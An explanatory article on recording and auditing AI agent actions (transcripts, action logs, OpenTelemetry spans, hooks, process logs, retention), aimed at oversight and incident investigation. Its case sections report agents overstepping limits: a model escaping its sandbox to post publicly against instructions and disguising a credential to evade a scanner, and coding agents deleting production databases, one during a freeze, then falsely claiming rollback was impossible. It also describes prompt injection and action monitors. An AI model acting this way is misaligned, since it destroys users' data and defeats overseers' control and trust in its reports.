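# Recording the actions of AI agents: coding assistants, DevOps agents, security scanners and trading bots

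## What a record of an agent's actions contains

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies and individuals now use agents to change code repositories, run cloud infrastructure, probe networks for weaknesses and place orders in financial markets.

Scripts and trading algorithms have long done some of this work, but a script follows steps its author wrote down, and anyone can read it afterwards. An agent's steps don't exist until the model produces them, and the same instruction can lead to different steps on the next run. To find out which agent acted, for which person and with which credential (called attribution), an investigator depends on whatever records somebody arranged to keep.

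### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test and push the change. Pushing uploads commits (saved sets of changes) from a local copy of a git repository to a shared copy on a host such as GitHub.

The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a long text containing standing instructions from the agent's developer, descriptions of the available tools, the request, and everything that has happened in the session so far. After reading and editing some files, the model returns a tool call, a structured request to run something. Here the tool is `shell` and the argument is `git push origin fix/date-parsing`.

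At this point the shared repository has not changed. The model has only produced text, which it cannot run. The harness parses the text, checks the command against its permission rules and may show it to the developer, who clicks "allow". The harness then starts a shell, which starts git. Git finds a credential on the machine, typically an access token or an SSH key, and presents it to the code host. The credential usually doesn't reach the model. The code host checks whether the account behind the credential may write to this branch, and either moves the branch to the new commit or refuses. Git prints a line or two about the outcome and exits with a number, which is 0 for success.

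The harness adds git's output to the session text and calls the model again. The model then outputs either another tool call or a final message that the test passes and the fix is on the branch.

### Four records of the same push

The harness keeps a transcript, the full text of the run, with little extra work because it already has to send that text back to the model at every turn. The company that serves the model may keep a copy too. The transcript contains the developer's request and the model's written reasoning, so it is the natural place to look for why the agent pushed. It lacks everything that happened without producing text. If the command had been `./release.sh`, the transcript would contain only the script's name and whatever the script printed, which may be nothing. Harnesses also cut long outputs and replace the early parts of long sessions with summaries. The written reasoning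 needs some caution, because earlier work cited in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) shows that it does not always match the reasoning behind a model's final action.

An action log has one structured entry per tool call. The harness or another program that the calls pass through writes the log, never the model. An action log is much easier to search than a transcript, but it contains little about the agent's reasons. It also leaves out what happens after a tool call ends. For example, a push can start an automatic build that delivers the new code to customers ten minutes later, but the entry will still show "exit code 0". An entry may also not show why a call failed. Nango, a company that sells software integrations, gives the example of an agent that failed to post a Slack message. The record of the tool call showed only an error, while a lower-level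 record of the underlying web request showed status 429, the code for too many requests.

The code host writes the target-side log, the record kept by the system acted upon. For a push, it would typically hold the account, the time, the branch and the commits before and after. Because this log does not depend on the harness, it includes actions that bypassed the harness. Cloud providers keep the same kind of record. The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* treats CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, as a complement to the agent's own logs. But a target-side log does not record commands that the developer refused, the prompt or the model. If the agent pushed with the developer's own token, the entry looks the same as one for a push by hand. The author's name in the commit does not help much, since git copies it from a local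 setting that anyone can edit. Comparing this log with the action log, which is called reconciliation, reveals actions that appear in only one of them.

The last kind of record is the self-report, the agent's own account of what it did, given when somebody asks. People turn to it first because it takes seconds and is in plain English. The model generates it like any other output, from the text in its context, and has no access to a log unless the harness provides one. A self-report can therefore omit whatever the transcript omitted, and it can also include events that never happened. It can provide leads to check against the other records, but it is weak evidence without them.

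### The fields of an entry

AWS recommends seven fields for a structured log entry: timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. An engineer can use these to find every action in a session and see how each one ended. They are not enough for attribution, because none of them records the person, the credential or the approver. If the model supplies the decision rationale, readers should trust that field only as much as they would any other self-report from the model.

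A fuller entry for the push might look like this (all the values are invented):

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 5 October 2026, start 14:03:22.418 UTC, end 14:03:24.007 UTC | Harness clock |
| Trace identifier | 7c1e0b52d94f4a6e8f3ab06d25c9e118 | Harness, at the start of the task |
| Agent and model version | repo-helper 2.3; example-model-2026-09-14 | Harness settings; the model provider's response |
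| Person | m.okafor | Login at the start of the session |
| Credential | Token no. 41, write access to one repository | Credential store (the number, never the secret) |
| Tool | shell | Tool call |
| Arguments | `git push origin fix/date-parsing` | Tool call |
| Result | Exit code 0; branch moved from a41f9c2 to 7be03d5 | Git's output |
| Approval | m.okafor, 14:03:19 UTC, for this exact command | Harness prompt |

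The harness copies the same trace identifier into every record of a task, which lets an investigator pick out the request, the test runs and the push from a log that also contains forty other sessions. By default, an ordinary git push does not send the identifier to the code host, so the investigator has to match this entry to the host's log using the commit 7be03d5, the account and the time. The result field should therefore contain the commit and not just "success".

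The model version should come from the provider's response. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that a program can ask for `gpt-4o` and receive an answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An investigator who wants to repeat the run needs the exact version.

The record should include both the person and the credential because they can differ. Ms Okafor started the session, but token 41 belongs to the agent alone, so the code host's log will distinguish the agent's pushes from hers. The approval field has to show whether she approved this exact command or a standing rule that lets every push through. An entry that reads "approved: yes" doesn't distinguish between the two.

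If the harness writes an entry only after a command finishes, a command that crashes the machine leaves no record. Writing one entry before the command runs and another afterwards avoids this. The log should include refused and failed calls as well as successful ones. AWS warns against logging only errors, because nobody can reconstruct a sequence of actions from the failures alone.

### Nested spans in OpenTelemetry

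Many harnesses have invented their own names for these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software, has been working on a shared vocabulary since April 2024, when it formed a group for generative AI.

Its basic unit is the span: a record of one operation, with a start, an end, a set of named attributes and a pointer to the parent operation that caused it. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree. In the vocabulary for generative AI, an `invoke_agent` span covers the run, a `chat` span covers each call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers each tool call. The developer's session would come out roughly like this:

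```
invoke_agent repo-helper
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool shell        (runs the tests)
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool shell        (git push)
└── chat example-model
```

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a tree of this shape for Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Not every agent produces one by default. According to AAIF's comparison of open-source agents, OpenClaw has an official plugin that exports spans, while Hermes relies more on its transcript.

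The tree can continue into another program. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard connection between agents and tool servers. The agent and the server produce separate traces unless they are linked. Under the conventions for MCP, new in version 1.39, the agent sends its trace identifier with the request. The server's span then sits under the agent's span, and one identifier covers the whole chain, as Greptime illustrates. This works only if both the agent and the server follow the conventions.

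The words in brackets in the tree above are annotations that a default trace would not contain. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the arguments and result of a tool call opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A harness that follows the defaults would therefore record that the agent used a tool called `shell` for 1.6 seconds without an error, but not that the agent pushed anything. The attribute table for `execute_tool` also has no field for a person, a credential or an approval, so an operator who wants those has to add them. The parent span includes more identifying information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and both the requested and the responding model.

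The defaults leave out prompts and outputs because these are large and often contain personal data, and the engineers who watch for slow requests have no need to read them. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. The design comes from performance monitoring, where systems commonly keep a sample of traces and discard the rest. A sample is enough to measure how long pushes take, but the trace of a particular push that someone needs to investigate may have been discarded.

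The vocabulary is still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its generative AI definitions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository has the status "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The old location now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, which points to the new one. Field names may still change, so two logs that follow "the conventions" can differ if their software dates from different months. Wang also notes that a convention only names the spans, which appear only if the agent's software emits them.

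### What to keep, and for how long

Those defaults are enough for engineers who want to find slow or expensive calls, but people who investigate harm need more. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which seldom include prompts, reasoning or tool output. They sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors (such as training or a faulty harness), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as a misread instruction), and then work out what information investigators would need to tell these causes apart.

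Their answer is that developers and deployers should by default store complete inputs and outputs, both for the model and for the other components of the agent. With these go timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. Developers should also keep a change log for every new version of the model and of the software around it. For tools the list is longer:

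- the actions that the agent took or attempted, and what the tool returned
- the instructions for the tool that the agent had received
- how the agent gained access, for instance with the user's credential, with the developer's, or through an account it created itself
- the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction
- any errors, and their causes

The items on access and state go beyond what most action logs record. For the push, the state before and after is two commits, which git already keeps. For a shopping site it is the contents of the cart, and for a database it could be terabytes of data. Ezell and colleagues also ask for a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve with each call. That description is an interpretation, so it would be safer to keep it in a separate field from the facts.

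They do not want all of this published. An incident report could include redacted logs, while the developer keeps the complete ones for investigators who ask. They suggest a default storage period that the developer extends when an investigation begins, and longer storage for agents where harm is more likely or more severe, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. AWS divides its logs by purpose: 7 to 14 days for debugging, 30 to 90 days for operations, and one to seven years for compliance. Under any such scheme, logs may be deleted before harm is discovered. If the push in the example introduced a flaw that somebody notices after four months, the commit would still exist but the transcript might not.

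The benefit of complete logs is still partly a guess. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Using only public information, they could say that Copilot may have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or may have recognised them and complied anyway. The incoming email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning might show which explanation is correct, but nobody outside Microsoft could check.

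Policy documents call the general aim auditability, meaning that authorised people should be able to reconstruct what an agent decided and did, both during the run and afterwards, and to verify the reconstruction. The agent's developer has to build the logging, which should include plans the model considered and dropped, if it wrote them down. The organisation that deploys the agent has to protect the logs and set up alerts on them. Where several agents hand work to each other, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep an unbroken record across them. Users need a simpler, readable list of what the agent did on their behalf, which takes them less time than approving each step.

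Verification is the harder part because it requires tamper-evident logs, which let a reader detect later changes. The logs also need protection because the prompts and tool arguments they contain are worth stealing. AWS advises operators to remove personal data before storing an entry, which protects people but may also remove details an investigator wants. For some systems, laws such as the EU AI Act set some of the record-keeping rules.

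### Four kinds of agent, and the time there is to read a log

A log entry does not stop an action. The push in the example took less than two seconds, so somebody who reads the entry the next morning can only use it to explain what happened. A rule in the harness, a monitoring program or a person at an approval prompt can prevent an action by checking the tool call and blocking it before it takes effect. A credential without write access to the branch would also have stopped the push.

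How much time there is depends on what the agent acts on.

| Agent | Acts on | Time until harm | Can someone undo it? | Who else is affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding assistant | Files and repositories | Often hours or days, until the code goes live | Mostly, from earlier commits; not for unsaved work or leaked secrets | Colleagues, users of the software |
| DevOps agent | Servers, databases, cloud settings | Seconds to minutes | Settings usually; deleted data only from a backup | Customers of the service |
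| Security scanner | Networks and the machines on them | Seconds, once it reaches a machine outside the agreed scope | No, if it has read or copied data | Owners of systems who never agreed to a test |
| Trading bot | Orders and payments | Milliseconds to seconds | Rarely, once a trade has executed | Counterparties, other traders |

A person reading alerts will nearly always be too late to stop a trading bot's bad order, so software has to check each order against price and size limits before it reaches the market. The bot's log needs more precise timestamps than the other agents' logs, and it needs the prices the bot had received when it decided to trade. Without both, a reviewer can't tell whether a bad trade came from a bad decision or from stale data.

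For a security scanner, the target address matters more than the command, because the same probe can be a routine test on one machine and an intrusion on another. An entry is therefore of little use unless it contains the target and the scope the client agreed to. A harness that has both can check the target against the scope before it sends a probe.

A DevOps agent can delete a database with one short request, and the request reveals almost nothing about the database's contents. A useful record describes the state of the database before the deletion and ideally includes the location of its backup. Just before the deletion, when the record is taken, is also a natural time to ask a person for approval.

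People have the most time to act on a record when the agent is a coding assistant. Git preserves earlier versions of whatever people commit, and many teams have a second person read a change before it goes live, so a record can still prevent harm hours after the push. The exception is actions on the developer's own machine, outside Git, where a deleted file may have no earlier version to restore.

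## A coding assistant working in a repository

A coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex usually runs on the developer's own computer, where it can access that person's files and credentials. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs in the background on a cloud machine and returns commits for the developer to review. So GitHub holds the session logs of its agent, while the fullest record of a Claude Code session is often a file on the developer's laptop.

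### Session files

Claude Code writes a transcript of each session to a plaintext file in the developer's home directory. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through a tool ends up there, including file contents, command output and pasted text. By default Claude Code deletes the file after 30 days. Willison (2025), a developer with 379 MB of these files, disliked the deletion and published a setting that delays it by 274 years. Codex has a similar local folder, which includes a `history.jsonl` file if the user has history switched on, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

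An investigator would want the transcript first, but it is easy to lose. A developer can stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, or delete all of a project's transcripts with `claude purge`. Only the operating system's file permissions protect the transcript, and the agent's shell commands normally run with the developer's permissions, so the agent could alter or delete its own transcript unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) prevents it. A company that wants to rely on transcripts has to copy them to another machine while sessions run.

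The model's provider also keeps a copy for a while. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, and keeps the data of consumers who allow training on it for five years. Some enterprise customers arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, although it may still hold a session that it flags for a policy violation. OpenAI lets business customers export prompts, responses and user identifiers through its Compliance API. These audit logs last at most 30 days, according to a practitioner's article, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026).

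### Hooks before and after a tool call

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes one event before each tool call, one after a successful call and one after a failed call. A hook can block the call at the first event. A team that logs only on the success event will have no record of failed calls. According to Anthropic, the hook receives the session identifier, the transcript's location, the working directory, the permission mode, and the tool's name and input. It can send all of this to a server the developer doesn't control.

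Hooks also run when the main agent starts a helper agent, and their input then includes the helper's identifier. Administrators can install hooks that users cannot disable. Codex also has hooks, but it loads those that come with a repository only if the user trusts the project. This precaution makes sense because a hook is a program, and a stranger's repository could include one.

Anthropic's documentation includes an example hook that blocks any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The hook searches only the text of the command, so it won't stop the agent from running `./clean.sh`, even if that script contains `rm -rf`.

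### What telemetry leaves out by default

Claude Code and Codex can both send events to a company's own log system in OpenTelemetry's format, but neither does so until somebody turns the export on. Anthropic's *Monitoring* and OpenAI's configuration guide give these defaults:

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export to the company's log system | Off | Off |
| With export on: the developer's prompt | Length only | Length only |
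| With export on: source of an approval | Settings, a hook or the user | Settings, the user or an automated reviewer |
| With export on: output of a tool | Size only | A snippet |

The automated reviewer is a second model that approves calls on the user's behalf. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) gave it a separate label in the Codex log, so an investigator can tell a model's approval from a person's.

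Another setting makes Claude Code export the text of shell commands and, after a successful commit, the commit's identifier, which an investigator can use to match the event to the repository. Other settings add prompts, responses and tool output. Even the most complete option, which exports every request to the model and every response, omits the model's extended thinking. A company that needs to know why the agent acted has to rely on the rest of what the model wrote.

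Claude Code has no account of its own, so its events contain the developer's identity, and a reader cannot tell from an event alone whether the developer knew about the command. If the company accesses the model with an API key or through Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only a random installation identifier and a session identifier, unless an administrator adds names.

An administrator can lock the address that Claude Code exports to, but a developer can still switch the export off unless the administrator locks that setting too. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a repository's configuration file, so a hostile repository can't redirect the log that way.

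### One command, 201 processes

Suppose the agent adds an image library to a project and runs `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages into a folder called `node_modules`. All the numbers in this example are invented. With command text switched on, the action log gets one entry, showing that `npm install` succeeded and took 38 seconds. The transcript also includes one line of output, "added 412 packages in 37s".

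Some packages include a script that runs on installation, if the settings allow it. Two of the 412 do here.

```
claude
└── bash -c "npm install"
    └── node (npm)                     writes 9,600 files
        ├── sh -c "node-gyp rebuild"   script of the image library
        │   └── node
        │       ├── python3
        │       └── make
        │           └── c++ (64 times)
        └── sh -c "node setup.js"      script of a small package
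            └── node
                └── curl               contacts an outside server
```

Each run of the compiler `c++` starts two more programs, so the one command starts 201 processes in all. The action log entry lists none of them. If `setup.js` read an access token from the developer's home directory and `curl` sent it away, the agent's record would look the same as for a harmless installation. The developer who clicked "allow" also saw only `npm install`.

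Claude Code has a partial remedy in tracing, a beta feature that is off by default. When tracing is on, every shell command inherits the trace identifier, and any program that reads the identifier can attach its own spans to the same trace. A company could make its own test scripts do this, but compilers usually don't, and someone writing a malicious script has no reason to include it.

### Process logs from the operating system

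A program cannot start another program without a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, an administrator can set a rule that makes the kernel's audit system log each of these requests with the time, user, program path, arguments, process number and parent process number. Windows and macOS have equivalents. For example, an investigator can find the shell that the assistant's harness started at 14:03 and follow the parent process numbers down to `curl`. Because systems reuse process numbers, the investigator also needs to match the start times.

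A script that deletes files through library calls starts no new process, so process events don't record the deletion, and file and network events need separate rules. File and network events can show that a program opened a file for writing or connected to an address, but usually not what it wrote or sent. When an agent runs `docker run`, Docker's background service starts the container, so the parent process IDs lead back to that service and the container's work falls outside the agent's process tree.

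The process log doesn't record why something happened either. According to Context Studios' *Running Codex Safely*, the machine's log at OpenAI shows that a process started or a file changed, and the Codex log adds the prompt, the approval and the tool call behind it.

The volume depends mostly on file events. If 50 developers' agents each run 100 commands like this one in a day, and a process event takes 1 KB and a file event 0.5 KB, the totals come to:

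| Record | One command | 5,000 commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action log entry | 1 KB | 5 MB |
| 201 process starts | 201 KB | 1 GB |
| 9,600 file writes | 4.8 MB | 24 GB |

This estimate is high for writes, because most commands are smaller than an installation, but it leaves out file reads, which would add a lot. Sampling is a poor way to save space because it could easily miss `curl`, which is one process in 201. A better compromise is to log every process start and network connection beneath the harness, but log file events only for a short list of sensitive paths, such as credential files and build settings.

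### The model that posted to GitHub

A sandbox with no network access would have stopped `curl`, unless the agent found a way out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had given a limited number of staff access to it. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

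OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. Under the contest's instructions, participants submit results as a pull request on GitHub, a public proposal to change the repository. The model followed those instructions instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and opened pull request 287. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

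OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

GitHub's public record shows what the model posted, but outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the hour before the post, because the company's article contains no extracts from its logs. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the article why the model followed the contest's instructions over OpenAI's. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so the model may have lost track of the Slack rule, or it may have had the rule in its context and disregarded it. The full transcript might help show which happened.

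In a different session, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions on an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these.

### Reviewing a sequence of actions

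Most safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden commands and asking a person about sensitive ones. They can miss harm that results from a combination of actions. For example, an agent might read a settings file to fix a database connection, copy part of the file, including the database password, into a test, commit the test and push it to a public repository. This publishes the password, but each step is routine, and the reviewer of the last one sees only `git push`.

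Making the single-action filter stricter also makes it stop more harmless calls. If it wrongly stops one harmless call in 1,000, a session of 2,000 such calls will have two false stops on average and about an 86% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^2000). People then loosen the filter or click "allow" without reading.

OpenAI's replacement is a monitor that examines the whole sequence so far for signs that the model is circumventing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions for longer, built new evaluations from the incidents, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done in long sessions.

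Such a monitor needs the original request, because only the instruction "only Slack" distinguished the pull request from an ordinary contest entry. Claude Code's or Codex's default telemetry would give the monitor only the length of that instruction.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed cases included one in which the model logged in to other running machines without a good reason, and another in which it tried to kill every process it could on a machine where its commands had hung. The kill command timed out before it ran. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention.

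This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no counts and no false-alarm rate. It acknowledges in a footnote that the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. The replays also used tasks where OpenAI already knew what could go wrong, and known problems are easier to catch than new ones.

A monitor that pauses the session after a public post also acts too late. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for this kind of problem in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only 6 clearly showed the point at which a person or rule could step in, and only 2 clearly showed a way to recover afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with a lot of technical detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so the figures describe what developers publish and may understate the controls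 they have. For a coding assistant, the natural place for the check is just before a push, a pull request or any other action that outsiders can see.

OpenAI also reviews all its internal Codex sessions together, using an AI triage agent described in *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026). The agent examines tool activity, approvals, results and network decisions, sorts them into expected behaviour, benign mistakes and cases to escalate, and passes its analysis to human reviewers.

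### Risks particular to repositories

Repositories often have credentials in or next to them, such as a `.env` file of passwords for local use. If an agent commits and pushes such a file, deleting it in the next commit is not enough, because git keeps the old version and so does everyone who has copied the repository. The owner has to revoke the credential, and to do that quickly they need to know which file the agent committed and when it reached the shared copy. The code host's log records the time of the push, which the commit does not.

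A coding agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including issues, comments, package documentation and web pages. Any of it may contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. Vaughan describes another option, where web searches use an index maintained by OpenAI instead of live pages, and claims that this removes the main route for injection from the web. This option doesn't protect against hostile text in the repository itself. As with EchoLeak, an investigator would need the exact text the agent read, which default telemetry does not contain. Text that isn't hostile can also misdirect an agent. In the NanoGPT case, ordinary contribution rules were enough to send a model somewhere its user had told it not to go.

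Build workflows are the files in a repository that define the automatic builds a push can start. Their commands run on another machine, often with credentials for publishing the software. An agent that edits one line of a workflow can therefore cause actions weeks later under a different account, and only the build system's log will contain them. These files rarely change, so requiring a second person to approve any change adds little work.

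Authorship becomes a bigger problem when something goes wrong, because a reviewer then wants to know which other commits the same agent made, and the repository may not show this.

### Is git history record enough?

A developer could reasonably object that git already does all this. It stores every committed version of every file, with the date and the author's name, and keeps it for years after Claude Code has deleted the transcript. Git's history is also harder to alter unnoticed than most action logs, because git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier. If someone changes an old commit, all later identifiers change, and anybody with an earlier copy can notice.

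Git records the leaked password well, because the history contains the file, the line and the commit. It records much less of `npm install`, because developers normally configure git to ignore `node_modules`. The history shows a changed list of packages but no trace of `curl`. In OpenAI's case, the pull request contains the code the model submitted, but not the instruction to use Slack or the hour the model spent on the sandbox. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a repository can preserve the details of a change only after it has happened. Git also has no record of anything the agent overwrote between two commits, and developers routinely combine a branch's commits into one before merging, which removes the intermediate steps.

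The names in a commit are the weakest part of the record. DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that Claude Code adds a co-author line naming the Claude model, and that one setting removes it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, describes a similar line for Codex, which a user can replace with any text or leave empty. VelvetShark recommends removing Claude's line so that commits will be "100% yours again". Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, instead sets the author's name itself to "Claude Code". A missing agent name is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the code.

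GitHub's agent makes its commits easier to trace. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announces that each of the agent's commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, with a link to the session's log in the commit message. A reviewer who doubts a change can follow the link to find the reasons for it. This helps only while the log, which is kept outside git, still exists. Git history alone is enough to see what changed in the committed files and to restore them, but not to answer most other questions about an agent.

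### Secrets, personal data and staff monitoring

More logging also creates risks. If a command prints a password, Claude Code writes it to the transcript. The password may then also be in the provider's copy and, with full telemetry on, in the company's log system. Someone who breaks into that system gets the credentials from every session at once. Prompts and test data can also contain customers' names and addresses.

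Redaction is the usual way to keep secrets out of these records. Anthropic leaves most content out of telemetry by default and advises companies that turn on content logging to filter sensitive values. Automatic filters work best on secrets with a recognisable format. For instance, when a user agrees to share a transcript with Anthropic, Claude Code removes keys and tokens that match known patterns but uploads the rest of the source code and conversation unchanged. A customer's address or a password such as `summerhouse42` could get through. Keeping secrets away from the agent is safer. Claude Code can block reads of credential files, and Codex can start programs without passing them environment variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.

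An investigator who sees `[REDACTED]` in two places can't tell whether the same secret was in both. A company could instead replace each secret with a code computed from it using a separate key. Matching codes would then show that the secret was the same without revealing it.

Access to records can also depend on role. According to owenlin0 (2026), a collaborator on the Codex project, OpenAI sends full Codex logs, including arguments and outputs, to its IT and security staff, while traces are meant to show engineers how fast requests run.

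Developers also have reason to worry about managers, because a company that installs telemetry for security could use it to rank its staff. With telemetry on, Claude Code's events include the developer's email address when it is available, and its metrics include lines of code changed and active time, with keyboard use counted separately. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. A company can replace names with codes and keep the key with the security team, though people in a team of four will still be easy to identify. It also helps to log who opens the logs, and to collect process events only beneath the harness, which excludes the developer's own commands.

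These protections depend on how Claude Code is set up. LangWatch, a company whose product displays agent traces, provides a setup command that turns on all four of Claude Code's content settings, because the company believes the content makes a trace worth reading. A developer who has read only Anthropic's documentation might wrongly assume that prompts stay private.

Short retention limits the damage from a break-in and reduces the temptation to monitor staff, but it leaves investigators with less evidence when a flaw is discovered late. A company can reduce this conflict by deleting prompts and outputs after 30 days and keeping a short entry with the command, time, approver and commit for a year. An investigator could still find out which session introduced the flaw and who approved the change, though probably not what the agent had read before it wrote the code.

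## Two coding agents that deleted production databases

A coding agent with access to a company's production database (the one the running product uses) can do damage that Git cannot undo, because Git restores committed files and normally holds no copy of a live database. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted data from a production database and then wrote an apologetic explanation. Much of the press coverage relied on those explanations.

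### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days using it to build a web app for a database of business contacts. A Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he built the app entirely on Replit and kept the data in Replit's own database. So one company supplied the agent, the hosting and the storage.

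Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was to change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he posted that the agent kept ignoring such freezes and had deleted the production database the day before, according to posts embedded in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

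When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when database queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent also rated the damage at 95 out of 100. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

This was false. Lemkin soon posted that the rollback had worked after all, in a message that the news site LatestLY reproduced. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Fortune and the software engineer Vanlightly credit Lemkin with restoring the data, while the Fast Company article credits Replit.

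Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically. It also improved rollbacks and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Before this, the freeze had apparently been only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live data during it.

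### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The day after the deletion, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data on a volume (a virtual disk that keeps its contents when a program restarts) hosted by Railway, a cloud provider.

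On Friday 24 April the agent was working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided without being told to that deleting a Railway volume would fix the problem. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then used `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to send Railway's API this instruction:

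```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, along with the backups stored on it. Crane gives the time as nine seconds but does not specify the start and end points.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

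### Crane's account and Railway's

Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said little publicly. After Crane alerted him on X, he replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for this. On the Monday he told Crane in a private message that the data was back. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, gives the company's detailed account.

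| Point | Crane | Railway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token | Made for domains; Railway gave no warning that it could do more; every token has full powers | Had account-wide access, the broadest of four levels; narrower levels existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
| The endpoint | Deleted a production volume without any confirmation | Ran any authenticated request at once; the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the API now does too |
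| The backups | On the same volume, so deleted with it | Looked unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters |
| The recovery | No answer after 30 hours, then Cooper's message that the data was back | All data recovered |

Both are partly right about the token. Crane overstates the problem when he writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by environment or resource, because Abdelwahab describes tokens for a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project. But none of these is limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains, so a project token that covered production might still have been able to delete the volume.

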